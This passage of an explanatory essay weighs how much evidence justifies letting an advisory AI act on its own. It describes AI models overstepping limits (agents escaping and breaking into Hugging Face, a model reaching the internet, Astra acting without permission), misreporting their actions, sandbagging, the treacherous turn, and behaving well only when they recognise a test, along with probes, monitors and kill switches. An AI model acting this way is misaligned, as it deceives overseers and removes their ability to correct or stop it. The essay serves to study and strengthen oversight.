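Good answers also accumulate slowly. If the bookkeeper's firm pays 40 invoices a week, or about 2,000 a year, collecting 10,000 answers takes five years. Developers replace their models every few months, so she might see only 1,000 answers from one model before the next arrives. Even if all of them are good, the model's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

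The formula assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the limit rises to 3/(nd). The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If reviewers noticed failures at that rate, finding none in 10,000 answers would be consistent with up to 2,200 failures per million actions.

It also assumes that the answers are independent trials. If the model's failures depend on the kind of invoice, and the firm has seen only 100 kinds, 10,000 answers amount to about 100 trials. The chance that the next unfamiliar kind causes a failure could be as high as 3%.

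### What changes once the system can act

Even a perfectly accurate count of a model's past failures only covers the conditions under which it was collected. When a model only advises a bookkeeper, the bookkeeper chooses which invoices to show it and asks about each one. Once the model has access to the inbox and the bank account, it also has to decide which emails are invoices and whether it has already paid them, and the earlier count doesn't cover those decisions.

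Connecting the model also changes what other people send it. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent during the first five years, and the model would fall for half of these. It then has about a 61% chance of getting through 10,000 invoices without a failure. Once criminals learn that it can pay by itself, they have much more reason to send it fakes. If one invoice in 100 is now fraudulent and the model still falls for half, it will make 5,000 bad payments per million invoices, nearly 17 times the most that its clean record seemed to allow.

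If the firm starts by letting the model pay only regular suppliers, the record will include real payments and real attempts at fraud, though criminals may save their best attempts until the model controls more money.

### Behaving well until the switch

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a worse way for a good record to mislead people, the *treacherous turn*. A system whose aims conflict with its makers' would do best to cooperate while they can still correct it or switch it off, and to pursue its own aims once they can't. The more intelligent the system is, the better it should understand this, so its behaviour might improve as it became more dangerous. An advisory system could therefore behave well until it was given actuators, and then start pursuing its own aims.

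Good answers are no evidence against the possibility that an adviser is waiting to be connected before it misbehaves, because such a system would give good answers too. Suppose that, before seeing any answers, people think there is a 90% chance that an adviser is sound, a 9% chance that it is careless and fails once in 1,000 answers, and a 1% chance that it is waiting to be connected. A careless system has only about one chance in 22,000 of giving 10,000 good answers in a row, so a clean record practically rules it out. The chance that the system is waiting rises slightly, to 1.1%, and more good answers won't lower it.

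The 1% is an invented number, and the real dispute is whether it should be much higher or lower. A treacherous turn requires a system to have an aim that lasts beyond a single conversation and enough self-control never to reveal it early. Systems that are bad at hiding their aims would probably come first and give people warning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had left signs of misbehaviour for weeks. But developers train against the failures they notice, and the record improves whether that training removes the cause or teaches a model to misbehave only where nobody is looking.

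A model could also behave better under test without planning to. If training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may have learned to behave well only in those situations. The result would be much the same for the bookkeeper, because the model's record would come from conditions that ended when she connected it.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

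Either kind of model has to tell the two situations apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability, called *evaluation awareness*, in 12 models. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and programming sessions. They showed each model the transcripts and asked questions such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or a live product. Different wordings suit different models, so they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20.

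The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the newest model scored highest, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall.

When six of the models judged real programming sessions, about half of their answers mistook the session for a test. This offers some protection, since a model that aimed to misbehave only in real use would have to hold back whenever it was unsure. But a connected system may be able to tell more easily, because it can look for further clues, such as whether a payment clears.

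These scores measure what models can do when asked. They don't show how often a model thinks about testing unprompted, and a model could have deliberately underperformed. The results also depend on which model produced the transcript. This explained about 11% of the variation in the judges' answers, and all of the judges found one Claude model's sessions the most like real use.

There is other evidence that models think about testing without being asked. Li and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in 2025. It reports that the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. In Apollo Research's earlier tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts that this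 model often understood exactly what a test was for.

Such counts are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention testing less than 1% of the time, but they don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

### Looking inside the model

Developers can check what a model has detected without relying on its answers. A network represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a *probe*, a simple formula that picks out a property from those numbers. Li and colleagues report that *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used probes to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in an open model with 70 billion weights. Other researchers found that evaluation awareness grows predictably with size in four families of open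 models.

Researchers can also *steer* a model by adding or removing the internal pattern associated with recognising a test. Several groups, including Anthropic, found that this changes how models behave in safety tests. This makes the original tests weaker evidence of safety, since the models behaved well partly because they recognised them. But steering also gives developers a way to check for a treacherous turn. If a model behaves just as well after they suppress its suspicion that it is being tested, its record is better evidence of how it will behave in real use. This assumes that they have suppressed all of the suspicion, which is hard to confirm. They also need access to the model's internal workings.

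Researchers can train a probe for evaluation awareness because they know which transcripts came from tests. A probe for hidden aims is harder to build because they have no models that they know to be waiting for actuators. They can practise on models trained to have hidden aims, but a probe that finds a planted aim could still miss one that arose by accident.

OpenAI already uses probes for a narrower purpose, which is to check every piece of text that its most capable models generate during training and tests with tools. Larger models then investigate anything suspicious. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed its records of the July break-in through the new system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The agents didn't reach Hugging Face until more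 than 30 hours after that point.

OpenAI had built the system after studying that incident, so the replay was an easy test. A fairer test came in September, when a model in training reached the internet and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. Both results concern misbehaviour that had already begun. A fast alarm is a reason to expect a connected AI to do less damage, but not to expect it to misbehave less often. Bengio and colleagues proved a limit on the chance of training a dangerous predictor, which would be evidence before any misbehaviour began, but nobody has measured the two quantities the limit depends on.

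### Capability thresholds

Developers' rules about access mostly start from what a model could do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards during development too. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

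A model fails only if it crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are adequate, as it did before releasing Astra.

The 2025 framework also leaves out much of what matters in deciding whether to connect an adviser. Its thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as subjects for research, but set no thresholds for them. It also moved persuasion, a danger an adviser poses without any tools, to other policies.

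Other developers use similar rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a shared commitment to halt development or deployment if safeguards can't manage the risks. *All the lab's AI safety plans* reports that Anthropic's 2025 policy went further for some very capable models, requiring the company to make a positive case that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. The company therefore had to explain why a dangerous model would have produced bad results, not just report that it had found none. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

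### Access in stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and then external release to customers, and requires a safety review before the model moves to each new stage. During research, OpenAI depends heavily on isolating its models, because it can't yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm. During internal use, employees use the model for practical work. They can then give it access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

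Internal use can reveal failures that tests miss, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model, but each stage gives evidence mainly about its own conditions. OpenAI's engineers are unusually good at noticing when a model misbehaves, and few of them try to defraud it, so their experience is weaker evidence of how safe the model would be with other users.

GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a model that fell short on safety. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report based on an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to the report, the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. The dishonesty is arguably worse for a developer that releases models in stages, because it makes the record from each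 stage less reliable.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible way to notice decline, but it doesn't show that either model is safe enough. Each model in a series could behave slightly better than the last and still be too dangerous for the permissions it receives.

### Outside evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will study models' internal workings. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company assessing four claims about *subversion*, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

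- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are good to test because people can say in advance what would refute them. A single confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the third. Together, the claims also make a clean record more informative, because a lack of incidents is much better evidence if monitors would have detected subversive reasoning and found none.

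Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI still decides whether to proceed, though the evaluators can embarrass it.

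### Safety cases

The UK AI Safety Institute defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Anthropic has adopted this definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have long relied on such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to decisions about developing and deploying AI. Anthropic thinks that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably impossible, and that a safety case would ideally establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

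By this definition, a safety case for a model that only gives advice doesn't cover the same model with a bank login, because both the use and the setting have changed. The developer would have to make a new case, though some of the evidence might carry over.

OpenAI published guidelines for building towards safety cases on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main recommendations. Developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which the result blocks further work. They should hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, since training on the reasoning could teach the model to disguise it. They should also store records where nobody can alter them. thezvi adds that staff are to state their objections before a run, and that the research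 lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve the run.

A training run would therefore fail if the model recognised tests too often or if one of those people refused approval. It is hard to set the recognition rate that should block a run, because a model capable enough to be worth connecting will probably recognise a clumsy test. Developers also need to use probes or steering as well as checking what the model writes, because a model that had learned to stop mentioning tests would otherwise pass even if it still noticed them.

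OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. More importantly for an advisory system, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply when a developer gives a finished model to staff or customers, which is when most connections happen. The reviews between stages that OpenAI described in November partly fill this gap.

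thezvi doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempt to break the rules to count as an incident even when something stops it. That would make the record much more informative. If 99 of every 100 attempts fail, a developer who counts only successes may wait a very long time for the first warning.

### Connecting too early, or never

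A standard of evidence can be too weak, so that people connect a harmful system, or too strict, so that they never connect a safe one. How strict it should be depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Suppose checking an invoice costs the firm £2 of the bookkeeper's time, and a bad payment loses it £2,000. If she would have caught every bad payment, letting the model pay by itself is worthwhile as long as it fails less than once in 1,000 payments. By the formula above, establishing that would take about 3,000 clean answers, or a year and a half of invoices. If a failure could cost £2 million, the rate would have to be below one in a million, and establishing that would take about three million clean answers, or 1,500 years of invoices.

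A record can therefore justify connecting a system whose failures do little damage, but nobody will ever have a record long enough to justify connecting one whose failures are rare and very damaging. The firm can get round this by limiting the damage a failure can do. If the bank limits the model to £2,000 a payment and £5,000 a week, the £2 million loss can't happen quickly, and a much shorter record is enough. Developers can do the same with permissions, although it is harder to cap the damage from code or persuasive messages than from payments.

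The calculation is too strict in one respect, because it leaves out the bookkeeper's own mistakes. If she misses one bad payment in 500 and the model misses one in 1,000, the firm loses money by waiting. Never connecting a system can also do much worse than waste time. If the Air Force had only ever let the F-16's ground warning system advise pilots, more of them would have died.

People who favour keeping AI advisory can reply that waiting too long is easier to correct than connecting too early, because a firm that has waited can still connect the model, but one that connected too early may have no money left. This is a strong reason for waiting when the possible harm is permanent and better evidence is expected. It is weaker when nobody is collecting that evidence, or when the people who would benefit from connecting the model can't wait.

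Waiting also doesn't stop less careful developers. Suppose a careful developer's connected system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 5% chance. The risk is 5% if the careful developer waits and all the customers go to the rival, but 1% if it connects first and wins them all. If both systems are used and their risks are independent, the total risk is about 6%, which is worse than if the careful developer had waited. Going first is therefore safer only if it keeps the more dangerous system out of use. Every developer has an interest in believing that it will.

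A developer that sells only advice can't fully choose the second policy, since its customers can write the loop themselves. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi expects competition to push customers into doing so. That pressure is a reason for rules that bind everyone, but it doesn't show that any particular connection is safe.

In a post of 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before each new threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Altman and Brockman suggest tracking progress partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece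 of text.

Perplexity could help decide when to require stronger evidence, but it doesn't show whether a model is trustworthy. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* notes that OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively. Common standards would let a careful company wait without losing customers, so OpenAI would also benefit commercially. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and if rivals had to meet the same standard, each developer would have less reason to connect a system early for fear of being overtaken.

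### Disconnecting again

People need less evidence for a step they can reverse. In one sense connection is easy to reverse, because the bookkeeper can change the bank password. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, an OpenAI system that can stop a research job's model from producing anything more within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room breaks down, the models it covers stop too. Raj adds that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and that OpenAI can already withdraw models it serves to customers.

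This works only while the developer runs the model. When OpenAI delayed the release of a publicly downloadable model in July 2025, Altman explained that nobody can recall the weights once they are out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. Stopping a model also doesn't reverse what it has already done.

Dependence is a slower problem. At 40 invoices a week, the bookkeeper could take over again by spending about three hours and 20 minutes a week checking them. But suppose the model works so well that the firm grows to 4,000 invoices a week without hiring anyone. Checking them by hand would then take 333 hours a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs. The firm would have to find and train those employees while its suppliers waited. Changing the password would be as easy as before, but it could ruin the firm.

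Large customers can sometimes leave one supplier, as the Pentagon did with Claude, but moving to another model doesn't return the work to people. A firm that wants to be able to return the work to people has to put effort into that in advance. For example, it could have the bookkeeper make the payments herself for one week every quarter and measure how far behind she falls.

The firm should also decide beforehand which failures would make it withdraw the login, because once it depends on the model, it will be tempted to excuse them. Even in its own research, OpenAI had trouble deciding whether to stop a run. During the September incident, a reviewer acknowledged the alarm, but the run didn't stop automatically. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut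 the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.
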